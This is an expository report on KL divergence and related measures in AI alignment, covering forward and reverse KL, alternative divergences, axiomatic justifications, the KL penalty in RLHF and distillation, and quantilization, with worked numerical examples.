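# KL divergence in AI alignment: why it is the default and what its asymmetry costs

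## What KL divergence measures and the alternatives to it

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler defined it in 1951 as a generalization of Claude Shannon's entropy, and many statisticians call it relative entropy. It matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a language model gives a probability distribution over the possible continuations of a text. KL is the usual measure of how much training has changed a model or how closely one model copies another.

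KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002), a survey of ten ways to compare distributions, points out that it is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Several arguments in alignment depend on the order of the two distributions, and a few fail because the triangle inequality does not hold.

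### The definition, with a coin

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. KL is therefore the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of P/Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base 2 it is the bit, and one bit equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal.

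KL(P‖Q) measures the average extra code length per outcome when outcomes follow P but the code was designed for Q. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to likelier outcomes, and the ideal length for an outcome of probability Q(x) is log₂(1/Q(x)) bits. Suppose a coin is fair, so P = (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, but an engineer believes it lands heads nine times in ten and designs the code for Q = (0.9, 0.1). Heads then takes 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits (fractional lengths make sense as averages over many tosses). Because the coin is fair, this code uses an average of 1.737 bits per toss, whereas a code designed for a fair coin uses exactly 1. The difference of 0.737 bits, or 0.511 nats, is KL(P‖Q).

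Suppose a forecaster's score each round is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If P is true, KL(P‖Q) is also the amount by which announcing Q instead of P lowers their average score. Ordinary language-model training minimizes a version of this forecasting loss, the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P (Amos 2026, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*). Training cannot change the entropy of P, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL by the same amount.

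If the roles are reversed, so that the coin is biased, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the engineer assumes it is fair, the ideal code needs 0.469 bits per toss and the engineer's code uses 1. The waste is 0.531 bits per toss, so KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.368 nats, compared with 0.511 nats for KL(P‖Q). It is smaller because someone who expects a fair coin is never badly surprised by a single toss, while someone who expects 90% heads and gets a fair coin has to use the long codeword for tails about half the time.

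### Forward and reverse

In most alignment uses, training changes one distribution while the other stays fixed. Forward KL here means KL(fixed‖trained), which averages under the fixed distribution. Reverse KL means KL(trained‖fixed), which averages under the trained one. Amos uses the names the same way. In the coin example, if P is fixed and Q is the model being trained, the forward KL is 0.511 and the reverse KL is 0.368.

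Papers use "forward" and "reverse" differently, so readers need to check the formula each time. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, calls KL(p₂, p₁) the reverse of KL(p₁, p₂) without reference to training. In *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026), a "forward" term pulls one distribution towards a second, and a "reverse" term pulls the second towards the first. Each term averages under its own target distribution, so both are forward by this report's convention.

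### Other ways to compare two distributions

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. One of the two coins lands tails with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1, so their TV is 0.4. If a harm is scored between 0 and 1, its average scores under P and Q differ by at most the TV.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. For the two coins, the mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and the KL divergences to it are 0.087 from P and 0.116 from Q, which average to 0.102. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result. JS never exceeds ln 2, even when the distributions have no outcome in common. Nielsen notes that its square root is a metric (a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical distributions, and obeys the triangle inequality).

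Chi-squared divergence is E_Q[(P/Q − 1)²], the average under Q of the squared difference between the density ratio P/Q and 1. The ratio is 0.56 for heads and 5 for tails. Tails contributes 0.1 × 4² = 1.6 of the total 1.78, so this measure is very sensitive to outcomes that are rare under Q but common under P.

The maximum density ratio is the largest value of P/Q across all outcomes, here 5. Its logarithm belongs to a family of divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced, in which a parameter called the order controls how much large ratios count. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never falls as the order rises. KL has order 1, the logarithm of one plus chi-squared has order 2, and the log maximum ratio has infinite order. For P against Q, the three values are 0.51, 1.02 and 1.61. A cap on the maximum ratio therefore also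 caps chi-squared and KL, but the maximum ratio can be arbitrarily large even when KL is small.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Turning one coin into the other requires moving 0.4 of the mass from one side to the other, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 times the distance between heads and tails. The user must choose that distance between outcomes, because the distributions don't determine it. For text, this means deciding how far apart two sentences are. If every pair of distinct outcomes is at distance 1, Wasserstein distance equals TV.

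KL in both directions, TV, JS and chi-squared are all f-divergences, which have the form E_Q[f(P/Q)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives KL(P‖Q), −log x gives KL(Q‖P), |x − 1|/2 gives TV and (x − 1)² gives chi-squared. Wasserstein distance and the maximum density ratio are not f-divergences.

| Measure | Symmetric | Upper bound | Metric | Needs a distance between outcomes |
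|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | no | none | no | no |
| Total variation | yes | 1 | yes | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | yes | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | only its square root | no |
| Chi-squared | no | none | no | no |
| Log maximum density ratio | no | none | no | no |
| Wasserstein | yes | largest distance between outcomes | yes | yes |

Conventions differ here as well. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the trained model in the first slot, so its table lists x log x under reverse KL. Nielsen inverts the ratio and averages under the first distribution, which makes −log the function for plain KL. The function that both papers give for JS yields 0.203 for the coins, twice the value defined above. Van Erven and Harremoës omit the factor of one half from TV, as does *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), so the coins' TV becomes 0.8 instead of 0.4. These factors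 of two do not change which model is closest, but they do change any numerical bound copied from one paper into another.

### When a probability goes to zero

The measures differ most when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that the other allows, as when P stays at (0.5, 0.5) and the probability of tails under Q shrinks toward zero.

| Measure | Q = (0.9, 0.1) | Q = (0.999, 0.001) | Q = (1, 0) |
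|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.511 | 2.76 | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.368 | 0.685 | 0.693 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| Chi-squared, E_Q[(P/Q − 1)²] | 1.78 | 249 | infinite |
| Chi-squared, E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] | 0.64 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Largest P/Q | 5 | 500 | infinite |
| Largest Q/P | 1.8 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Wasserstein, heads and tails 1 apart | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.5 |

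KL(P‖Q), chi-squared and the maximum ratio all become infinite when the probability of tails under Q reaches zero. Each time tails becomes ten times rarer under Q, KL(P‖Q) rises by only about 1.15 nats, while chi-squared and the maximum ratio grow roughly tenfold. With P and Q exchanged, all three stay finite, because P gives positive probability to every outcome Q can produce. TV, JS and Wasserstein distance barely change between the last two columns, where the probability of tails under Q falls from one in a thousand to zero.

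Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most the square root of KL/2, for either order of the arguments. For the coins, the smaller KL value gives an upper bound of 0.43, close to the true TV of 0.4. But TV gives no upper bound on KL. The last column, for example, has a TV of 0.5 and an infinite KL.

The KL divergence between language models is seldom infinite. The models turn raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a positive probability as long as the scores are finite. In practice, though, the log ratio can still be very large on an outcome to which one of the models assigns almost no probability.

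### One bell curve fitted to two

The direction of KL also determines what a model does when it cannot match its target. The standard illustration fits a model that can form only one peak to a target with two. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student, and *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) uses a mixture of bell curves and a single bell curve.

Suppose the target P is an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, and Q is a single bell curve with adjustable centre and width. Two candidates for Q are a broad curve and a narrow one. The broad curve has the same mean and variance as P, so its centre is 0 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. The narrow curve matches the right-hand curve in P exactly.

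| Candidate Q | Forward KL(P‖Q) | Reverse KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, centre 0, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is much lower for the broad curve than for the narrow one. Half of the draws from P fall on the left-hand peak, where the narrow curve has almost no probability, so each of them adds a huge log ratio. This behaviour is called mass-covering, because the model has to put some probability wherever the target does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the point to training on text, where a model that gave zero probability to any passage in its training data would incur an infinite loss. But the broad curve also puts probability where the target has little. Its density is highest at 0, midway between the peaks, where it is about 28 times the target's.

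Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve. The average is now over draws from Q, so the peak that Q misses doesn't enter it, while any draw that lands in the gap between the peaks raises the divergence a lot. The narrow curve's divergence is only about ln 2, because the curve is twice as dense as the target over the one peak it covers. This is called mode-seeking behaviour (a mode is a peak).

This picture depends on the model being too simple for its target. As Amos notes, a model that can reproduce P exactly reaches zero divergence in both directions, so the choice of direction does not affect the optimum. Even when the model cannot match its target, reverse KL is not always mode-seeking. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), the mode-seeking bias can disappear when the gap between student and teacher grows too large. In the limit of a flat teacher, reverse KL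 becomes equivalent to forward KL and spreads the student out. In the paper's experiments with large language models, reverse KL did not produce this spreading on average, so the exception may matter more in theory than in current practice.

### Four uses in alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements, typically people's choices between pairs of answers. The learned reward is imperfect, so developers keep the model close to a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. In Wu and colleagues' notation, training maximizes the average of r − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀), where r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and η is a constant that controls how far π can move from π₀. This is reverse KL because the trained model comes first. *Future-KL Regularized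 GRPO* (2026) describes reverse KL as discouraging answers that are unlikely under the reference model, and forward KL as penalizing the trained model for giving too little probability to answers that the reference model supports.

Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. At each position in a text, both models give a distribution over the next token, and training reduces the divergence between the two distributions, averaged over many contexts. Amos lists forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), and reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), as common choices of divergence, together with a generalized JS divergence. The contexts can come from a fixed dataset or from text that the student writes. A developer can combine either direction of KL with either source of contexts, though the two choices are easy to confuse because reverse KL and student-written contexts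 both involve sampling from the student.

Work on abstraction uses KL to measure error, with no training involved. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents with different internal concepts can translate between them. They consider observed parts X₁, X₂, ... and a hidden variable Λ that should explain everything the parts have in common. For separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium, Λ would be the temperature. If the explanation is perfect, the parts are independent once Λ is known, and the joint distribution factors into P(Λ) times the product of the P(Xᵢ given Λ). Wentworth and Lorell define the approximation error as KL(true distribution‖factored version), which in coding terms is the average extra code length from treating the parts as independent given Λ when they are not quite so. They also want each part alone to reveal Λ, as any one chunk of gas reveals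 the temperature. The same KL formula measures the shortfall, and here it reduces to the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. A variable that meets both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent. Since neither distribution is being trained, the labels forward and reverse do not strictly apply, but the true distribution always comes first.

Quantilization limits optimization without using KL divergence. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest estimated utility. In the procedure described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as one weighted by how likely a human is to take them, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction. Carey (2019) gives the formal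 definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, where D(a) is the base probability of action a and q is the fraction. The quantilizer takes each action above the cut-off with probability D(a)/q, takes the action at the cut-off with whatever probability remains, and never takes the others. This caps the density ratio at 1/q, so with q = 0.1 no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

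Van Erven and Harremoës show that restricting a distribution to an event of probability q gives a distribution whose Rényi divergence from the original is ln(1/q) at every order. So if the cut-off falls cleanly between two actions, KL(quantilizer‖base) equals the log maximum ratio, which is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. KL(base‖quantilizer) is infinite, because the quantilizer gives zero probability to actions that the base distribution allows. But a limit of 2.30 nats on KL is much weaker than a tenfold limit on the ratio. An agent could follow the base distribution nine times in ten and otherwise take one particular action whose base probability is one in a million. Its KL from the base distribution would be only 1.06 nats, less than half that of the quantilizer, but it would make that action 100,000 times as likely.

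## Why KL became the default

Several theorems show that only KL divergence has certain mathematical properties, which explains part of its popularity. KL also takes little computation with a language model. The KL penalty in RLHF came from control theory, and the researchers who brought it over had reasons that would mostly have justified other penalties too.

### The chain rule

A language model writes a text one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Let π be the trained model and ρ the reference model, and take a text of two tokens, y₁ and y₂. Each model's probability for the text is a product of two factors, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

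log( π(y₁,y₂) / ρ(y₁,y₂) ) = log( π(y₁) / ρ(y₁) ) + log( π(y₂|y₁) / ρ(y₂|y₁) ).

Averaging both sides over texts written by π gives

KL(π‖ρ) = KL(first token) + average over y₁ from π of KL(second token, given y₁).

The same two steps extend the sum to every later token, a result called the chain rule. It lets a developer work out a divergence over all possible texts, which are too many to list, from the next-token probabilities the models already produce. It also means the total grows with length, so 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

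Total variation has no such equality. Its per-token values add up only to an upper bound, which for long texts soon passes 1 and becomes useless. Chi-squared has a chain rule, but it weights what follows y₁ by π(y₁)²/ρ(y₁), whereas KL weights it by π(y₁). If training has made an opening word ten times as likely, chi-squared counts everything after that word ten times as much as KL does.

*A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) proves that the chain rule nearly defines KL. Only KL and its constant multiples satisfy the chain rule and three other conditions: relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, every distribution has zero divergence from itself, and the measure's dependence on the second distribution is not mathematically pathological. The zero condition is necessary because cross-entropy satisfies all the others.

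In the proof, the logarithm comes from the chain rule. Suppose P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives probability αβ. An observer could learn the outcome all at once, or in two stages to which Q gives probabilities α and β. The chain rule requires the total divergence to be the same either way, so the measure has to turn a product of probabilities into a sum, which only the logarithm does.

Language models meet the theorem's technical assumptions. It covers finite sets of outcomes, and a finite vocabulary with a maximum length gives a finite set of texts. Softmax keeps the divergence finite. But the theorem is a reason to choose KL only for someone who wants this particular chain rule, which weights later tokens by how often the first distribution reaches them. A developer who worries about a disastrous but very rare continuation may not want that weighting.

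### A score that depends on one probability

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by announcing the probabilities they believe. The log score, −log of the probability announced for the actual outcome, is proper. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper score that ignores the probabilities announced for the other outcomes. Most papers credit this result to Bernardo in 1979, but Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, reports that the first general proof has been attributed to Fischer (1972).

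If a forecaster believes p, announces q, and receives a smooth loss f(qₖ) when outcome k occurs, the expected loss is Σ pₖ f(qₖ). Announcing q = p minimizes this loss for every p only if pₖ f′(pₖ) is the same for every outcome k. With three or more outcomes, x f′(x) must therefore be constant, so f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With only two outcomes, each probability determines the other, so many other scores also make honesty optimal.

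For the log score, the extra expected loss from announcing Q instead of P is the KL divergence, but other proper scores give other divergences. The Brier score, for example, sums squared errors over all outcomes, so its divergence is the squared Euclidean distance between P and Q.

The log score depends only on the probability assigned to the observed outcome. This matters little for a single token, because the model computes the whole next-token distribution anyway. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) presents the Brier and spherical scores as alternatives, and cites an old criticism that the log score is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast. For a whole text, depending on one probability matters a great deal. A model can easily compute the probability of a given text, but a Brier score over texts would need a sum over every text the model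 might have written.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a more general argument for the log score. Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and every language model is an imperfect forecaster, so the choice of score matters. Du prefers the log score because it translates directly into probabilities and bits, and because a smooth change of variable does not affect how it ranks forecasters. The second advantage applies to continuous quantities such as temperature and matters little for tokens.

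The uniqueness also depends on reading "depends on one probability" strictly. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes scores that use the forecast density in a small neighbourhood of the outcome. The simplest, due to Hyvärinen, does not require scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. That helps with models for which the scaling takes a lot of computation, but softmax already does this scaling for each token.

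This result supports forward KL, with the true distribution or the teacher as the first argument, as a loss for pretraining and distillation. It gives much less support to the RLHF penalty, where the trained model comes first and nobody is using the reference model to forecast the trained model's answers.

### Axioms for revising a distribution

Another group of theorems concerns how to update a distribution given new information. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a 1978 naval research report that became a journal article in 1980, Shore and Johnson considered someone who has a prior distribution p and then learns the expected values of some quantities. Many distributions may fit those values, and the person has to choose one, q. Shore and Johnson required the choice to be unique and independent of the coordinate system. They also required it to be the same whether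 independent systems are treated separately or jointly, and whether a subset of states is treated on its own or as part of the whole.

Shore and Johnson proved that any method that minimizes some function and meets these axioms makes the same choice as minimizing KL(q‖p). (They called this quantity cross-entropy, a name that now usually means something else.) The proof had a gap for discrete outcomes, the kind language models have. *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"* (Johnson and Shore, 1983) closed the gap by adding an axiom that the prior should stay the same if the new information already agrees with it.

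Csiszar (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy*, separated the axioms to show what each one contributes. Suppose a forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then learns only that the chance of rain is 0.5. One axiom, weak scaling, keeps sun and cloud in their old ratio of 5 to 3, which gives 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.5. Minimizing the squared straight-line distance would instead subtract 0.15 from both, giving 0.35 and 0.15 and changing the ratio to 7 to 3. Another axiom, transitivity, requires that updating on part of the information and then on all of it give the same result as updating once on all of it.

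Given some basic conditions, weak scaling restricts the choice to f-divergences, and transitivity restricts it to Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the gap at P between a convex function Φ and its tangent at Q. With Φ(P) = Σ pₖ log pₖ the gap is KL(P‖Q), and with Φ(P) = Σ pₖ² it is squared distance. Only KL belongs to both families. The theorem covers strictly positive distributions over at least five outcomes, with information given as linear constraints. Next-token distributions easily meet the first two of these requirements.

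Grouping outcomes together never increases an f-divergence. If an evaluator sorts two models' answers into "harmful" and "harmless", the divergence between their rates of harm is at most the divergence between their full distributions over answers. KL, TV, JS and chi-squared all have this property.

Bregman divergences satisfy a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Let P* be the revised weather forecast above and P any other forecast with a 0.5 chance of rain, such as (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Then KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖P*) + KL(P*‖Q), which for this example is 0.412 = 0.189 + 0.223. Bregman divergences are also the divergences that proper scores produce, because the expected loss of each forecast is a linear function of the forecaster's beliefs, and these linear functions are tangent to the concave function that gives the best achievable loss. None of the other f-divergences in this comparison is a Bregman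 divergence, so none is the expected extra loss under a proper score.

Both derivations put the new distribution in KL's first argument, as the reverse KL in RLHF does. The mathematics also matches, because the optimal KL-penalized model has the smallest KL from the reference of any model with the same average reward. The interpretation is harder to apply to RLHF. The axioms describe how someone should update after learning a fact about the world, whereas an RLHF developer chooses how much average reward to seek by setting the penalty's strength. The axioms also don't account for errors in the reward itself.

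The conditions in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy* (Baez and Fritz, 2014) fit work on abstraction better. The paper considers a system with finitely many states, a measurement that gives a reading for each state, and a hypothesis about how likely each state is given the reading. The hypothesis and the true frequencies of the readings together imply a distribution over states, and KL measures how far the true distribution is from it. Only multiples of KL meet all four of the paper's conditions: the measure must add up over successive measurements, average when a coin decides which of two measurements to make, be zero when the hypothesis is exactly right, and be lower semicontinuous, which means that its value may suddenly drop in the limit but never jump up.

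Baez and Fritz show that the theorem fails without semicontinuity. Their counterexample is a measure that is zero when two distributions allow the same outcomes and infinite otherwise. It meets all the other conditions, yet it would be zero for any two softmax models with the same vocabulary. In Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents, the reading is the hidden variable, and the hypothesis is that the observed parts are independent once that variable is known. If all the variables are finite, the theorem's setting applies directly to the error in that hypothesis.

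Claude Shannon, who gave the first axioms for entropy, thought such results were "in no way necessary for the theory" and that the real justification lay in what the quantities could do. Csiszár largely agrees, and sees a benefit of the axiomatic work in that it can show that no new measure has a given set of properties.

### Telling two distributions apart

The strongest justification of Shannon's kind comes from repeated sampling. If n independent draws come from Q, the probability that their frequencies look like P is roughly exp(−n KL(P‖Q)), a result due to Ivan Sanov (1957). A related theorem, Stein's lemma, applies to tests of whether n draws came from P or from Q. If the chance of wrongly rejecting P is fixed at, say, 5%, the best test's chance of wrongly accepting P shrinks at the same exponential rate as n grows.

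The asymmetry of KL reflects a difference in how likely each of two coins is to produce results typical of the other. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. A fair coin gives exactly 90 heads with probability about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is 2.6 million times higher. KL is 0.511 in the first case and 0.368 in the second, which over 100 tosses gives exponential factors of about e⁻⁵¹ and e⁻³⁷. A symmetric measure would have the same value in both cases.

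Both theorems are about many independent draws from fixed distributions. They apply to an auditor who gives a model the same prompt thousands of times to check whether its developer has changed it. They do not apply in this form to the tokens of a single answer, which are not independent. The RLHF penalty also has a different purpose from the auditor's test. A developer wants to prevent bad answers, and a model that is hard to tell from its reference in a hundred samples can still give a terrible answer in the next one.

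### What makes KL convenient

During RLHF, the model being trained already writes answers for the reward model to score. A developer can estimate reverse KL from those answers by running them through the reference model and comparing the two models' log-probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives the reward at the end of the answer and a penalty of β(log π − log ρ) on each token. Here π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the token, and β sets the penalty's strength.

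The estimate is noisy. Suppose π is the biased coin and ρ the fair one, so the true KL is 0.368. Each head contributes 0.588 and each tail contributes −1.609, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. *DMoERM* (2024) notes this problem and uses half the square of the log ratio instead. That cannot be negative, but it averages 0.285 for the coins, so it estimates a different quantity, which is close to the KL only when the models are nearly the same.

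KL's advantage over the other f-divergences comes from the chain rule, not from sampling. All of them can be estimated from the same sampled answers and the same two probabilities, because each is an average of some function of the ratio. TV, for instance, is the average of max(0, 1 − ρ/π) over answers from π. But for the other measures, the developer needs the ratio for the whole answer. If the log ratio is 10 nats, π gives the answer 22,000 times the probability that ρ does, and the TV term is 0.99995 out of a possible 1. Moving somewhat closer to the reference would then barely change the penalty. A developer could apply TV to each token separately, but the total would no longer be the TV between the two distributions over answers.

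Forward KL is convenient because ordinary pretraining already minimizes it, up to a constant. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that minimizing the log score on data is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation. Developers have fast code for this, and distillation can reuse it by replacing the observed token with the teacher's probabilities. KL also gives the optimal RLHF model an explicit formula, though Wu and colleagues show that Jensen-Shannon divergence does too.

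### How the penalty reached RLHF

The KL penalty is older than language models. KL-control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, penalizes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for diverging from a given distribution. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a well-known reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, similarly limits how far each update may move the policy from its previous version. Its reference point therefore changes during training, while the reference model in RLHF usually stays fixed, so the RLHF penalty limits how far the policy moves from that model over the whole of training.

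Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied KL-control to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They wanted to learn from a fixed collection of conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, without generating new conversations during training. Reinforcement learning does badly in that situation because the algorithm estimates the value of each possible next word, and its estimates are noisy where there is little data. Choosing the word with the highest estimate therefore favours words whose value the algorithm has overestimated. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives it many chances to make this mistake, and there are no new conversations to correct it.

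Jaques and colleagues maximized reward minus KL(policy‖pretrained model) over the whole sequence, and split the KL penalty into one term per word. Each term adds log p, the log-probability under the pretrained model, and subtracts log π, the log-probability under the policy. They added log p to keep the model to realistic words that the data are likely to cover, and subtracted log π to reward variety, because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few repeated replies. They found that KL-control worked better than a method that constrains the policy differently, by sampling candidate words from the pretrained model and taking the one with the highest estimated value. This comparison doesn't show whether KL works better than another divergence.

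Two months later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty into RLHF and credited Jaques's group for it. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles, using the reward r − β log(π/ρ). They listed three purposes for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output.
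- It keeps the model within the range where the learned reward is valid. The reward model had first learned from texts written by ρ, so its scores become less reliable as π moves away.
- In the style tasks it is part of the definition of the task, because people judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The first purpose is a reason to use reverse KL specifically, because the −log π term produces the entropy bonus. Any penalty that discourages text unlikely under the reference model would serve the other two.

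Ziegler and colleagues also used KL to make training runs comparable. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they set a target KL and adjusted β by up to 2% at each update to reach it. One target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied a known reward, a larger KL allowed a higher reward but made the text less natural.

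Later work kept the penalty and much of the reasoning behind it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) again gives exploration and staying near the samples that the reward model saw in training as reasons for the penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds a more theoretical argument. It treats alignment as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, and shows that training with a KL penalty approximates the resulting posterior. This is a good reason to use reverse KL if one accepts the reward as the right kind of evidence, but the penalty was already standard by then.

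### Does wanting symmetry mean KL is the wrong tool?

Some critics argue that KL should be asymmetric because it measures how badly a false distribution models a true one, and the two distributions have different roles. On their view, anyone who wishes KL were symmetric should suspect that they need a different measure.

One reply is that subjective probabilities have no "true" distribution. Whether the two distributions being compared belong to two people or to one, neither has a special claim to be the one used to take the average. The word "cost" also seems to bring in an idea from outside probability theory.

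Scoring rules address part of this reply. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines the divergence of any proper score as the extra loss someone expects if they believe P and announce Q instead of P. P only has to be what that person believes, so KL makes sense for subjective probabilities as long as one distribution is used to evaluate the other. The loss does come from outside, from whatever decision the forecast will inform, and different decisions lead to different proper scores and divergences. KL is the right measure of extra loss for someone whose losses are logarithmic, as in coding.

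A weaker version of the critics' point holds. The two distributions need different roles, but neither has to be true. RLHF meets this condition. The reference model is not the truth about anything, but the trained model will answer users, so it is reasonable to average over its answers. The condition is harder to meet when two agents with equal standing compare their beliefs, or when a proof has to go from P to Q and then on to a third distribution. In those cases, wanting symmetry is a fair sign that another measure would serve better, though it would lack some of KL's other properties.

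| Property | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a text is the sum of average per-token values | yes | no | no, the sum is only an upper bound | only with different weights | no |
| Never rises when outcomes are grouped | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on the chosen distance |
| Is the expected extra loss under a proper score (Bregman) | yes | no | no | no | no |
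| Gives the error rate for many independent draws | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Can be estimated from the trained model's own texts | yes, token by token | yes, from whole-text ratios | yes, from whole-text ratios | yes, but a few texts can dominate | no, it also needs texts from the reference model |

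## What the direction decides when a reward is optimized

RLHF balances reward against a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Perfect training would produce the model with the best trade-off, and for most divergences in use, that model has an explicit formula. With both reverse and forward KL, equally rewarded answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. The two directions differ in how much probability a bad answer keeps, and in what happens to a highly rewarded answer that the reference model almost never gives.

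### The optimum under reverse KL

Let π be the trained model, π_ref the reference model, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the usual objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values sum to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives a distribution,

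π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, so the best model is π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes maximizing the penalized reward as equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to this reward-tilted target. Any other model π scores exactly β KL(π‖π*) lower than π*.

For example, a question might have three possible answers. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The reference model gives A 80% of the time, B 2% and C 18%, and β is 0.1. The factor exp(r/β) is then e¹⁰, about 22,000, for A and B, and 1 for C. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 97.56% for A, 2.44% for B and 0.001% for C. C is now very unlikely, but A is still 40 times as likely as B because their equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

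### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of A over C are 4.4 to 1, and the evidence multiplies them by 22,000, which gives posterior odds of about 98,000 to 1. The evidence doesn't distinguish A from B, so their odds stay at the prior's 40 to 1. Halving β squares the factor of 22,000, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

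Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, a model maximizes average reward by producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and cite repetitive or disfluent output in earlier work on translation, summarization and dialogue. They also note that Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a forward KL to a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalized training. From these two observations, they credit the divergence for the success of RLHF.

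On this view, a developer chooses a target distribution and, separately, a way to approximate it. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear could take the reference model, set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero, and rescale the rest. Sampling from the reference model and redrawing whenever a text contains a swear word produces exactly that distribution. The optimum in the three-answer example is nearly a distribution of this kind, since redrawing every C would also give A 97.56% of the time.

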